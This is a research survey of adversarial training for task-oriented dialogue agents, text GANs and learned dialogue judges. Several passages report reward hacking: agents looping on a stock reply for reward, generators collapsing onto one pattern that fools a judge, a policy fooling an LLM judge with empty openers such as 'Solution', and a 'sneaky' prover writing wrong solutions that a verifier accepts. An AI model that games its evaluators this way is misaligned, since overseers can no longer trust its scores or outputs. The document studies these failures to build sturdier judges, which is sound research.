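Nobody can check whether a reply in open conversation was right, so chatbot researchers had to judge discriminator rewards by variety, overlap with human replies and people's opinions. But if a user wants a cheap Thai restaurant in the city centre, a program can check whether the dialogue found one. In *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2018) trained an agent for such dialogues, using a discriminator that scores the whole conversation after it ends. The discriminator's reward improved the agent's success rate more than a hand-designed reward, but less than true success labels. In later experiments on harder tasks, co-trained discriminators sometimes helped a lot and sometimes made agents worse.

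### One score at the end

Liu and Lane's agent looks up restaurants. Each user wants a certain area, type of food and price range, and asks for details such as a phone number. The agent picks from a list of actions, such as "confirm the type of food", instead of writing sentences. A recurrent network summarizes the dialogue so far and estimates the user's requirements. The policy uses this summary, the estimates and the number of matching restaurants to choose the next action. Because there are so few possible actions, the agent is much more likely to sample a good one than a chatbot is to sample a good ten-word reply.

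The discriminator reads the finished dialogue, including the search results, and outputs D, the probability that the dialogue was successful. The agent gets no reward before the end. For a dialogue of K turns, Liu and Lane give turn k the discounted reward

R_k = 0.95^(K − k) × D.

They then subtract a baseline V, predicted from the state of the dialogue at that turn, and update the agent by policy gradient.

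Suppose the agent misunderstands the user at turn 2 of a four-turn dialogue, and the discriminator gives the finished dialogue 0.2. With invented but reasonable baselines, the results for each turn are as follows.

| Turn | Discounted reward | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

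The baseline prevents a penalty on turns 3 and 4, because the prediction has already dropped by then. But turn 2 is penalized only slightly more than turn 1, although nothing was wrong with turn 1. This is the same credit assignment problem that occurs with words, but between turns.

Liu and Lane first trained the agent by maximum likelihood and had it talk to a simulated user, a neural network trained on the same data. They then trained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues as positive examples and 500 random ones as negative examples. In each pass of the main loop, the agent held 25 dialogues with the simulated user and learned from their scores. The discriminator then trained on those 25 as negative examples and on dialogues from the successful set as positive ones.

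### What the agent was imitating

Liu and Lane wanted their agent to complete tasks in a way indistinguishable from a human agent, but none of their positive examples came from a human agent. Some came from the DSTC2 dataset, which has 1,612 training dialogues in which crowdworkers phoned automated restaurant-information systems. The rest came from the pre-trained agent's own conversations with the simulated user. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps the agent to resemble successful dialogues, regardless of who conducted them.

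Liu and Lane counted a dialogue as successful if the agent's final estimates matched all the user's requirements and the agent had supplied every detail the user asked for. They tested four ways of combining the discriminator's vectors for the individual turns into one vector for the dialogue, each on 1,000 simulated dialogues.

| How the discriminator combines turns | Accuracy | Average score, successful dialogues | Average score, failed dialogues |
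|---|---|---|---|
| Final state in each direction | 67.4% | 0.580 | 0.275 |
| Largest value in each position | 70.6% | 0.588 | 0.272 |
| Plain average | 68.8% | 0.561 | 0.268 |
| Average weighted by attention | 65.2% | 0.541 | 0.285 |

Taking the largest values worked best and gave the most stable training. The attention version was the least accurate and most often made training diverge, probably because it had too few examples to learn good weights. The gap between these two versions is probably real, but the smaller differences could be chance. The best discriminator still misjudged about three dialogues in ten, but successful dialogues scored more than twice as high as failed ones on average, which is a large enough difference for policy gradient training to work.

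Liu and Lane varied the number of labelled successes used to train the discriminator from 100 to 1,000. With 100, the rewards were no use for learning a good policy, and 250 brought no clear improvement. Larger numbers made a better policy more likely. Labelling hundreds of dialogues is a lot of work for a task with three requirements, but it is much less than asking a user for feedback after every training dialogue.

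### Against a hand-designed reward and the truth

Liu and Lane compared the discriminator with two other rewards. Their hand-designed reward gave the agent one point for each requirement it had estimated correctly and, if all were correct, another point for each request it had handled. The "oracle" reward was 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one.

After 6,000 training dialogues, the discriminator's reward had improved the success rate by 7.4% over the pre-trained agent, and the hand-designed reward by 4.2%. The oracle did best, as expected. Liu and Lane conclude that it is hard to design a reward that matches the real goal. Their hand-designed reward does not match it, because it gives credit for partly correct estimates even if the dialogue fails.

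However, the hand-designed reward is a weak baseline, because anyone who can compute it knows what the user wanted and could compute the oracle reward instead. The discriminator is useful when developers have some labelled dialogues but don't know what each new user wants. In that case, the 7.4% gain over no further training is the more relevant result.

Training was also less stable with the discriminator's reward than with the hand-designed one. Liu and Lane attribute this to the changing reward. Performance stabilized only as both networks approached convergence.

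### When success looks unfamiliar

Liu and Lane also identified covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later, as a problem that more training can make worse. Some of the discriminator's positive examples came from the agent before reinforcement learning. As the agent changes, it may find new ways to succeed that look nothing like those examples. The discriminator gives these new approaches low scores, and the agent learns to avoid them.

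Retraining the discriminator doesn't fix this, because every new dialogue by the agent goes into the training data as a negative example, even if it succeeded. Suppose a new kind of successful dialogue makes up 30% of the agent's output but none of the positive examples. The ideal score, p/(p + q), is then 0/(0 + 0.3), or zero. A chatbot's discriminator has the same weakness, but it is much harder to notice in open conversation.

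Liu and Lane's remedy borrows from DAgger, an imitation-learning method that lets the learner act, has an expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. In their version, users occasionally report that a dialogue went well, and those dialogues are added to the discriminator's positive examples. If the new kind of dialogue made up 10% of the positive examples, its ideal score would rise from zero to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25.

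They tested this with positive feedback 10% and 20% of the time. Both settings led to a higher success rate than training without feedback, though Liu and Lane show the gains only as curves, without exact numbers. They didn't test how much the agent would gain from using the same feedback directly as a reward, so some of the improvement could come from having more information about which dialogues succeed, rather than from correcting the discriminator's blind spot.

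DAgger is still in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that fix software or search the web, where a verifier marks each finished attempt as a pass or fail.

### Judging one action at a time

A year before Liu and Lane, Peng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning*, had used a discriminator that scores single actions. Their agent books cinema tickets and succeeds if it books a ticket that meets the user's requirements. The discriminator takes the state of the dialogue, s, and the agent's action, a, and estimates the probability D that the action came from an expert. The reward for the action is

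−log(1 − D(s, a)).

An action with a D of 0.1 earns 0.11, one with 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with 0.9 earns 2.30. (The paper's formula for training the discriminator has the labels the other way round, which would reward the agent for being unlike the experts. This is presumably a slip.)

Peng and colleagues didn't rely on this reward alone, which they thought impractical with so many possible states and actions. They alternated it with the ordinary reward for completing the task, using an actor-critic method for both. The actor is the policy, and a critic predicts the future reward from each state. The update for an action depends on

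r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. This measures how much better or worse things look after the action than before. In the four-turn example, with the same discount of 0.95, it is −0.35 for the mistake at turn 2 and about zero for every other turn, so turn 1 no longer shares the blame. This works only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

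| Agent | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 41.34% | 16.00 |
| Actor-critic, task reward only | 81.24% | 15.43 |
| BBQN-MAP, a method that explores uncertain actions | 81.56% | 18.75 |
| Actor-critic with discriminator | 87.52% | 13.52 |

The results are averages over five runs, each tested on simulated dialogues. The agent with the discriminator also learned faster and more steadily than the others, even though the discriminator had only 50 expert dialogues to learn from. So few could be enough because each dialogue contains many actions and the agent could still learn from the task reward which dialogues succeeded.

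Peng and colleagues took the 50 successful expert dialogues from an agent they had trained earlier, so the experts were again not people. They don't report what the plain actor-critic agent would have gained from imitating those dialogues directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a discriminator.

### Does likeness go with success?

The method assumes that an agent that behaves more like the experts will succeed more often. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) tested this assumption on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 human conversations in which one person helps another with hotels, trains, restaurants and other needs, often several in one conversation. They reran Liu and Lane's method and compared it with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, trained with a hand-made reward. Their own system, GDPL, trains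 a reward network alongside the agent to score every turn.

| Agent | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, hand-made reward | 59.1% | 9.83 |
| Liu and Lane's method | 61.2% | 12.47 |
| GDPL, all rewards moved to the last turn | 76.4% | 7.49 |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 7.64 |
| Human dialogues | 75.0% | 7.37 |

Liu and Lane's advantage over a hand-made reward shrank to about two percentage points. Rewarding every turn adds about ten points, judging by the two versions of GDPL. This can't be the only reason for GDPL's lead, since the version that rewards only the last turn still beats Liu and Lane's method by 15 points.

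Takanobu and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's dialogue lengths matched those of people. Of the five methods they compared, GDPL came closest and succeeded most often, and the least successful method was furthest off. Liu and Lane's method was an exception. It matched human lengths less closely than PPO did but had a slightly higher success rate. Length is a crude measure of likeness, so these results support the assumption only weakly.

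The human dialogues succeeded 75% of the time, possibly because the people playing users forgot to ask for everything on their list. An agent that reproduced these dialogues perfectly would also score 75%. To do better, as GDPL did, an agent has to act differently from the human examples, and a perfect discriminator would give it a lower reward for doing so.

In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran the control missing from the Stanford chatbot experiment. They trained agents on MultiWOZ, with 300 possible actions, using two kinds of co-trained reward and regular updates on human dialogues. These agents succeeded about 81% of the time. An agent given only the human-dialogue updates, at the same frequency, did better, so adding the co-trained rewards had reduced performance.

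Both methods competed with their own, and they say they tried various settings without success. Takanobu and colleagues, who devised one of the two, had got much better results from it with about half as many actions and a policy that could choose several at once. Still, the failure adds to the doubt about how much the discriminator contributed in the Stanford work.

Li, Lee and colleagues had better results with a frozen discriminator. They trained it against a temporary generator of states and actions, then added log D to a hand-made reward for success. This raised the success rate from 87.0% to 98.5% and shortened the average dialogue from 15.0 turns to 11.0. They also used the discriminator to score an agent trained only on the hand-made reward. The agent's scores rose as it learned, although it was never rewarded for resembling people. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments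 that human likeness and task success increase together, at least while an agent is still learning the basics.

An agent can also collect reward without completing the task. In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well* (2023), Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues examined what co-training contributes to GDPL. When they removed it and froze the reward, the agent increasingly got stuck in loops, with the user asking for details of a restaurant and the agent repeatedly answering "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" Each turn looked like something from a human dialogue and received a positive reward, so repeating it raised the agent's total. Co-training suppressed the loops because a state-action pair that the agent overuses soon loses its reward. Peng and colleagues' reward is also never negative, but their task reward may have prevented the same problem.

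But after about ten of the 50 rounds of training, the co-trained agent's success rate began to fall. The agent was announcing more and more often that nothing suitable was available. People say this too when it is true, but here the simulated user ended the dialogue at once, leaving requests unanswered and bookings unmade. Shimoyama and colleagues regard this as mode collapse. When they removed dialogues containing such announcements from the human data, the decline didn't occur. They got a higher success rate than GDPL's by using a frozen reward with a large hand-written penalty for repetition, the one fault that co-training had been correcting.

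The shift to a plausible stock reply was visible in the success rate, but in open chat it could have gone unnoticed for a long time. All of these success rates depend on the simulated user, however. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced their rule-based simulator with a neural one that often responded unreasonably, GDPL's success rate fell to 19.7%, and Liu and Lane's method, at 16.4%, dropped below PPO's 18.3%.

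More recently, researchers have applied the discriminator to the simulated user instead. *DIAL* (2025) trains language models to play users and uses a discriminator's scores to decide which of two responses the model should prefer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives a simulator a reward of 1 if a discriminator rates its side of the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. A separate reward measures how much of the assigned task the simulator covers, because a simulated user can sound real without making the requests its task requires.

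## An audit of text-generating adversarial networks: quality gained by losing variety

A program that counted successes exposed the booking agent's drift towards one convenient announcement, but researchers who train networks to write free text have no such count. From 2016 they published several adversarial text generators, most of which they tested only on the quality of individual sentences. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (GANs are generative adversarial networks), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) checked whether the reported gains were real. They found that an ordinary maximum likelihood model could beat the published adversarial scores if they lowered its sampling temperature. When they compared models at equal variety, no adversarial model did better than the likelihood model.

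### The problem adversarial training was meant to solve

The usual argument for these networks was that they would address exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and having to continue the model's own text. After a mistake, a model may be continuing text unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. If a model has a 1% chance per word of going off track and never recovers, about 18% of its 20-word sentences and 33% of its 40-word sentences will go wrong.

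Yu and colleagues gave this as a reason for building SeqGAN, which learns from sentences it generates. If the argument is right, likelihood models should be weakest on long text, and adversarial training should help most there.

### A test that a single sentence can win

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data. A recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, took the place of a human author and generated 10,000 sequences of 20 made-up words. A generator trained on these and then produced its own sequences. Yu and colleagues scored those by their average negative log-probability per word under the oracle, which can be computed exactly and is lower for better sequences.

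LeakGAN, introduced in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017), gives its generator the discriminator's internal features during generation. Its developers used the same test and also scored the oracle's own sequences. Caccia and colleagues added a model trained by maximum likelihood and sampled at three temperatures.

| Source of the sequences | Score (lower is better) |
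|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |
| The oracle itself | 5.75 |

Earlier papers compared the models at temperature 1, where the likelihood model comes last. At temperature 0.4, it easily beats both adversarial networks without further training. But it also beats the oracle, even though no model can imitate the oracle better than the oracle itself.

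The score can be split into two parts:

score = entropy of the generator + reverse KL divergence from the oracle.

Entropy measures how varied the generator's output is. The divergence can't be negative, so a generator's entropy can't exceed its score. The oracle's entropy is 5.75. If Caccia and colleagues used the same oracle, their model at 0.4 must be less varied than the data it was trained on. At 0.001 it writes practically the same sequence every time. Its entropy is about zero, so divergence makes up almost all of its score of 4.58 per word, yet that score is the best in the table.

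The 5.50 score shows that a generator can score better on the test by losing variety, which could also explain SeqGAN's and LeakGAN's scores. The score is therefore not evidence that the likelihood model is better.

Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, reran the experiment with a distance that penalizes both bad sequences and missing ones. Lower is better on both measures. SeqGAN still beat maximum likelihood on the original score, summed over 20 words (163.2 against 167.0), but was clearly worse on the two-sided distance (10.1 against 7.1).

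Tests on real text had the same weakness. For free text, BLEU measures how many of a sentence's short word sequences appear anywhere in a collection of real sentences, so a model that only repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score. Human ratings of single sentences don't measure variety either. LeakGAN's developers showed 62 people individual sentences, and people judged its news sentences to be real 55% of the time, compared with 65% for genuine ones.

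LeakGAN's developers had also used a higher temperature in training than in sampling, which makes it harder to tell what their method contributed. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 adversarial generators that differed only in training temperature, and those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied output. A generator trained at a high temperature compensates by widening the gaps between its word scores, and the wider gaps remain when the temperature is lowered for sampling.

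### The temperature sweep

A temperature of α raises each word's probability to the power 1/α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives each reply to "How was your day?" exactly the same probability as people do, with each reply treated as one word.

| Temperature | "Fine" | "Tiring" | "Don't ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
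| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In longer text, a low temperature also removes the odd word choices that spoil sentences. Caccia and colleagues show this with a likelihood model trained on news. At temperature 2, its sentences are ungrammatical. At 1, they are mostly grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they are good and still varied. At 0, the model always writes the same sentence, about a company whose shares rose "1.5 percent to 1.81 percent".

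Every generator therefore has a range of possible results, and a paper that reports one point per model may only show where each model happened to fall in its range. If model A writes better sentences and model B writes more varied ones, those single points don't show which model is better. The temperature sweep samples each model at many temperatures and plots quality against variety, which gives a curve for each model. If A's quality is higher than B's at every level of variety, A is the better model. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user wants.

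Caccia and colleagues measured quality and variety in several ways. On the artificial data, they used the oracle's score for quality, and for variety the probability that the generator gives to sequences it hasn't seen. On news text they used two pairs of measures:

- BLEU for quality and self-BLEU for variety. Self-BLEU compares each generated sentence with the model's other sentences, so a high value means repetition.
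- A language model score for quality and a reverse one for variety. The first asks how well a model trained on real text predicts the generated text. The second asks how well a model trained on the generated text predicts real text, which it can't do if the generator left a lot out.

Changing the temperature word by word isn't quite the same as changing it for whole sentences. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time, followed by any of ten equally likely endings, and with "Yes" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. The most likely sentence starts with "Yes" and has a probability of 0.4, but at temperature 0 the model starts with "The" and writes a sentence with a probability of 0.06. Caccia and colleagues tried two methods that reduce this problem, including one that discards any sentence to which the model gives a low probability. Both produced slightly better text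 but took much more computation, and the likelihood model still did better than the adversarial one.

### Three hundred trials against fifty

The audit is fair only if the adversarial model gets a proper chance. Caccia and colleagues built their own adversarial generator with improvements from several earlier papers, such as pre-training, word-level rewards, a learned baseline, LeakGAN's shared features and regular updates on real text. They could switch each improvement on or off, and they tried 300 combinations of features and settings for each dataset. For the likelihood model, they used the same code with adversarial training turned off, and they gave it one-sixth as many trials.

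On the artificial data, the audit's own adversarial generator did better than the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, but the likelihood model beat all three at every level of variety. Cooperative training, a related method that doesn't use policy gradient, roughly matched the likelihood model on the artificial data and did worse than it on news text.

The news results for five-word sequences are below. The adversarial figures come from a comparison by the developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, so a badly done rerun can't explain them.

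| Source of the text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN and TextGAN on both quality and variety. It has far better quality than the other three but less variety, so this table alone isn't enough to rank them. In the temperature sweep, the likelihood model still has higher BLEU at the temperatures where it is as varied as they are. The language model scores give the same ranking.

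The measures are rather poor. LeakGAN and the likelihood model both beat real text on BLEU. When Caccia and colleagues tuned the likelihood model to match real text on BLEU, its sentences made little sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model that only looks at the last few words almost matches real text on both BLEU and self-BLEU, although its text is very bad. But the adversarial generators lost on all of the measures, so the case against them is stronger than any one measure.

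Montahaei and colleagues tested temperatures from about 0.3 to 5 on image captions, news and film reviews, and maximum likelihood again did best overall. They used existing implementations with standard settings, so their results are a fair picture of what someone who downloaded the code would get, but a weaker test of adversarial training at its best. On captions, RankGAN had a higher BLEU than the likelihood model, 0.376 against 0.334, so it would have won on quality alone. But its self-BLEU was also much higher, 0.402 against 0.268, which means its captions were less varied.

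### What adversarial training did to the generator

Caccia and colleagues report that a generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training replaced maximum likelihood. They infer this from a sudden rise in the generator's average negative log-probability on unseen real text. This number rises when a model stops writing certain kinds of sentence, because the model then gives them a very low probability. It also rises if the model gets worse in other ways, so it doesn't measure variety alone. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, so Li and colleagues at Stanford probably saw the same effect when their chatbot's perplexity rose sharply within hours.

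An experiment in *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) suggests why the generator narrows so quickly. The researchers trained a discriminator on summaries that a likelihood model had sampled at temperature 1. On average, human summaries scored 0.79 and other summaries sampled at temperature 1 scored 0.23, but the same model's summaries at temperature 0 scored 0.76, nearly as high as the human ones. Such summaries hardly ever turn up among random samples, so the discriminator had not learned to recognize them as machine-written. A generator trained against it could more than triple its reward by becoming more predictable.

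Retraining should close this loophole, but it can open another. Scialom and colleagues trained a discriminator on temperature-0 summaries, and it scored those 0.17 but temperature-1 summaries 0.84. This looks like the cycling in the three-reply example. When they trained one discriminator on several temperatures at once, it detected the summaries from all of them but classified human text with less confidence.

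*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) measured the lost variety by comparing a likelihood model with several adversarial ones on short, simple sentences. Human raters gave the simplest form of SeqGAN 3.49 out of 5 and the likelihood model 3.37, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But SeqGAN wrote about 34,900 distinct four-word sequences, against 43,500 for the likelihood model, and its reverse language model score was worse, at 94.6 against 80.3. Tuan and Lee's counting task showed much the same tradeoff, with MaskGAN losing eight points of recall.

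The adversarial models that did best had hardly changed since pre-training. Among Caccia and colleagues' 300 trials, the best had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pre-training. Semeniuta and colleagues searched 100 settings per model and selected by Fréchet distance, which turns sentences into vectors and measures how far the distribution of generated sentences is from that of real ones. The best setting used the lowest learning rate for the generator, which they say amounts to no adversarial training at all. Li's advice to lower the learning rate when the Stanford chatbot "exploded" may also have worked by keeping the chatbot close to the likelihood model it started from.

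Reproducing the published results was also hard. Caccia and colleagues note in a footnote that most of the official implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse, but they give no figures, and it isn't clear how many systems they mean or how hard they tried to fix them. Semeniuta and colleagues give a likely reason. Adversarial generators were very sensitive to their settings and random starting weights, and papers tended to report only the best run, so someone who repeats an experiment once will usually get a worse result.

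### Was exposure bias the real problem?

News sentences are long by the standards of this research, so exposure bias was most likely to hurt the likelihood model there. Caccia and colleagues conclude that it did less damage than the difficulties of adversarial training, though exposure bias may still be harmful.

Direct measurements of exposure bias disagree. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had models continue either real text or their own. The models did somewhat better with real text, but the damage from their own text was limited and didn't seem to build up as they wrote. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that errors do accumulate and that perplexity can't reveal this. If so, perplexity is an incomplete test of likelihood models, since it is computed by giving the model real words at every step.

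Scialom and colleagues offer a third kind of evidence. As texts got longer, a discriminator became better at spotting passages written entirely by a model than passages in which only the last word was the model's. They see this as a possible sign that errors accumulate. But the first kind of passage contains more machine-written words, so it would be easier to spot even if errors didn't accumulate.

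### Better ways to train adversarially

If the best adversarial generators were likelihood models that adversarial training had changed only slightly, then adversarial training may never have been tested by itself. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested it by training a generator, ScratchGAN, without maximum likelihood, though ScratchGAN starts with word vectors that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

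When the researchers added the method's components one at a time, larger batches (512 sentences per update on news text) improved results the most. Regularizing the discriminator also helped a lot. They updated the two networks equally often. The Stanford ratio of five discriminator updates per generator update didn't work for them.

ScratchGAN's training was stable and never collapsed in 50 runs with different random starts. Its Fréchet distance from real news was 0.015, against 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without pre-training, and was slightly better than the likelihood model's across a temperature sweep. On BLEU and self-BLEU, ScratchGAN came closer to the likelihood model than earlier adversarial networks had, but remained behind. The reverse language model score suggested that the likelihood model still produced more varied text, which fits its much lower perplexity.

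ScratchGAN's win on Fréchet distance should count for less because De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used that measure to choose the best version of the model. They chose the best likelihood model by perplexity, and it won on perplexity. Neither model produced good text. One ScratchGAN sentence begins "Keith is also held in 2005", and one from the likelihood model begins "It came out the five days of the developing player".

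Scialom and colleagues went further by changing how the generator explores. They started from a pre-trained likelihood model, and ordinary adversarial training made it worse along the whole sweep, as in the earlier audits. They then sampled the generator's sentences for training at a low temperature, such as 0.3, and trained the discriminator on similar sentences so that it was accurate where the generator was being rewarded. They weighted each sentence by how much more or less often the generator would normally write it, which kept the average update the same as for ordinary sampling. This version beat maximum likelihood at every point of the sweep on news text. This is only one result, measured with BLEU and self-BLEU, but it shows that the audit's finding about the training methods of 2016 to 2018 does not apply to every possible use of a discriminator.

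### From free text to replies

Caccia and colleagues tested models that write sentences from nothing. A chatbot answers a message, so applying their verdict to dialogue is an inference.

StepGAN, DP-GAN and AIM all produced more varied replies than maximum likelihood, so the dialogue results seem to show a gain in variety rather than a loss. However, variety in dialogue can mean either how much replies differ between messages or how many different replies a chatbot could give to the same message. StepGAN's figures, for instance, measure only the first kind, because they are based on the single most likely reply to each of many messages. A chatbot could have more stock phrases overall and still have fewer possible answers to "How was your day?"

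The closest evidence comes from Scialom and colleagues' tests on writing questions about a passage and summarizing news, where the model responds to an input, as in dialogue. Ordinary adversarial training lowered BLEU from 19.65 to 18.84 for questions and from 15.94 to 13.23 for summaries. Training on low-temperature samples raised it to 20.23 and 16.04. A variant drew most of its training sentences with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely words at each step, and scored higher still, at 20.55 and 16.86. In tests with a larger model, human judges rated this variant's questions as more fluent than the likelihood model's, 4.36 to 3.80 out of 5, but no easier to answer. These tests measured only quality, and a passage has fewer good summaries than a message has good replies, so they provide little evidence about lost variety in conversation.

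Temperature sweeps can also be run on chatbot replies. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares chat models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and finds that a reward for both quality and variety gives a better quality-variety curve than GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. Researchers who build other kinds of text generators also still use sweeps, because a model can raise its quality score by losing variety. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) warns that collapsing a model's entropy can make its quality score artificially good, and *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) compares models only where their entropy is equal.

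Testing the Stanford chatbot across a range of temperatures would have needed no new training. Li and colleagues reported results for their likelihood model at temperature 1, where it often wrote nonsense, and with greedy search, equivalent to temperature 0, where its replies were dull. They didn't report results for the temperatures in between, where Caccia and colleagues' news model wrote its best text.

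## Training the judge against its own attackers: Microsoft's Adversarial Turing Test

Caccia and colleagues judged adversarial training by the generator it produced. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research used it to try to build an automatic judge that chatbots could not easily fool. They trained a generator only to find the judge's weaknesses. Against the most successful attacking generator, their judge was right 85% of the time, compared with 41% for a judge trained in the ordinary adversarial way. On replies sampled from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which none of the judges had trained on, its lead was much smaller, 63% to 59%.

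### Attack and defence

The judge started out as a classifier that much the same team had built for *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It compares two replies to the same Reddit message, one by a person and one by the chatbot DialoGPT. It gives each reply a number h, and training raises

log [exp(h of human reply) / (exp(h of human reply) + exp(h of machine reply))].

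If the human reply scores 2 and the machine reply scores 1, the judge assigns a 73% probability to the right answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the human reply scores higher, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the best possible judge, the score h equals log(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the message, where p and q are how often people and the machine give that reply. This score therefore ranks the replies to a message in the same order as the ideal discriminator's score, p/(p + q).

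In the attack phase, a generator with DialoGPT's design learns by policy gradient to raise its score from the judge. The score is h converted to a number between 0 and 1. The generator samples several replies to each message, and their average score is the baseline. If four replies score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. This baseline requires no critic, and it falls as soon as the scores do, unlike the Stanford critic's predictions.

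The attack ends when the judge's accuracy on validation data falls below a lower threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. In the defence phase, the judge trains on the attacks until its accuracy rises above an upper threshold or it reaches its own step limit. One attack and one defence make a turn. The game ends once accuracy has stayed above the upper threshold for several turns in a row; the full game took about 30 turns. The length of each phase therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, whereas the Stanford system uses a fixed ratio of updates.

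### What the attackers found

By turn 5, the generator answered the question "Why does anything exist?" with a garbled mock-biblical sentence that begins "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother" and ends in made-up words. The judge classified it as human. The judge had trained on replies from people and from DialoGPT, and DialoGPT doesn't write like this, so the training data had no examples of such text labeled as machine-written.

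By turn 40, the successful attack on the same question was "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no", followed by a remark that there is nothing inside out. This isn't a good answer, but a Reddit user might have written it. Gao and colleagues think this is the right direction because an ideal judge should fail only on replies that closely resemble human ones. We can't tell from the two examples how typical this change was.

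When the only reward came from the human-or-machine classifier, the generator also settled on a single pattern that fooled the judge in most conversations, almost regardless of the message. Policy gradient makes this likely because a trick that works for every message earns a reward in every batch, while a convincing answer to one question is rewarded only when that question comes up. Retraining can teach the judge to reject the trick, but it would learn little about its other weaknesses from thousands of near-identical attacks.

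Much larger judges have the same problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* in which the policy collapsed into producing empty openers such as "Solution", which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model, marked as correct answers. They largely fixed this in new judges by adding 20,000 empty openers to the training data, labelled as wrong answers.

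### Why the judge forgot old attacks

When Gao and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training, the discriminator learned to detect its latest attacker but did poorly against earlier ones. At every stage of training, it did worse than guessing against at least one past attacker.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, explain forgetting by treating each new version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator. New learning overwrites old because the updates use no examples from earlier generators, and because what separates real data from current fakes may be useless against earlier ones. They demonstrated this on points in eight clusters around a circle, the same kind of data Metz and colleagues had used to study mode collapse. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator could therefore return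 to its old fakes, and it kept moving around the circle indefinitely.

Collapse makes forgetting worse. If all the fakes fall in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from the real data with a crude rule, such as "anything further to the left is real", without learning what real data look like.

To fix this, Gao and colleagues keep the attacks from every earlier turn and train the judge on all of them. A defence phase succeeds only when accuracy is above the upper threshold on each stored set separately, so high accuracy on other attacks can't offset a forgotten one. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) had already applied the idea to images. It attributes the return of old flaws to the discriminator's "lack of memory", and takes half of each training batch of generated images from a store of past output. Researchers who trained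 language models with a discriminator in 2026 also kept a buffer of old replies.

### Starting each attack afresh

Stored attacks protect the judge but don't improve the attacker. An attacker that has learned to write garbled text is hard to retrain to write fluently, because it samples few fluent replies for training to reinforce. Once the judge learns to reject one kind of garbled text, the attacker may simply look for another.

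Gao and colleagues therefore reset the generator to its pre-trained weights before every attack. Each new attacker starts out writing ordinary Reddit English and is trained from there to find a weakness in the judge. They report that this worked better than continuing from the previous attacker. Resetting would make no sense if the aim were a better chatbot, since it discards everything the generator has learned since pre-training.

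*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, also uses resets and stored attacks. A small verifier learns to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and a larger "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data change, as each round's prover solutions are added.

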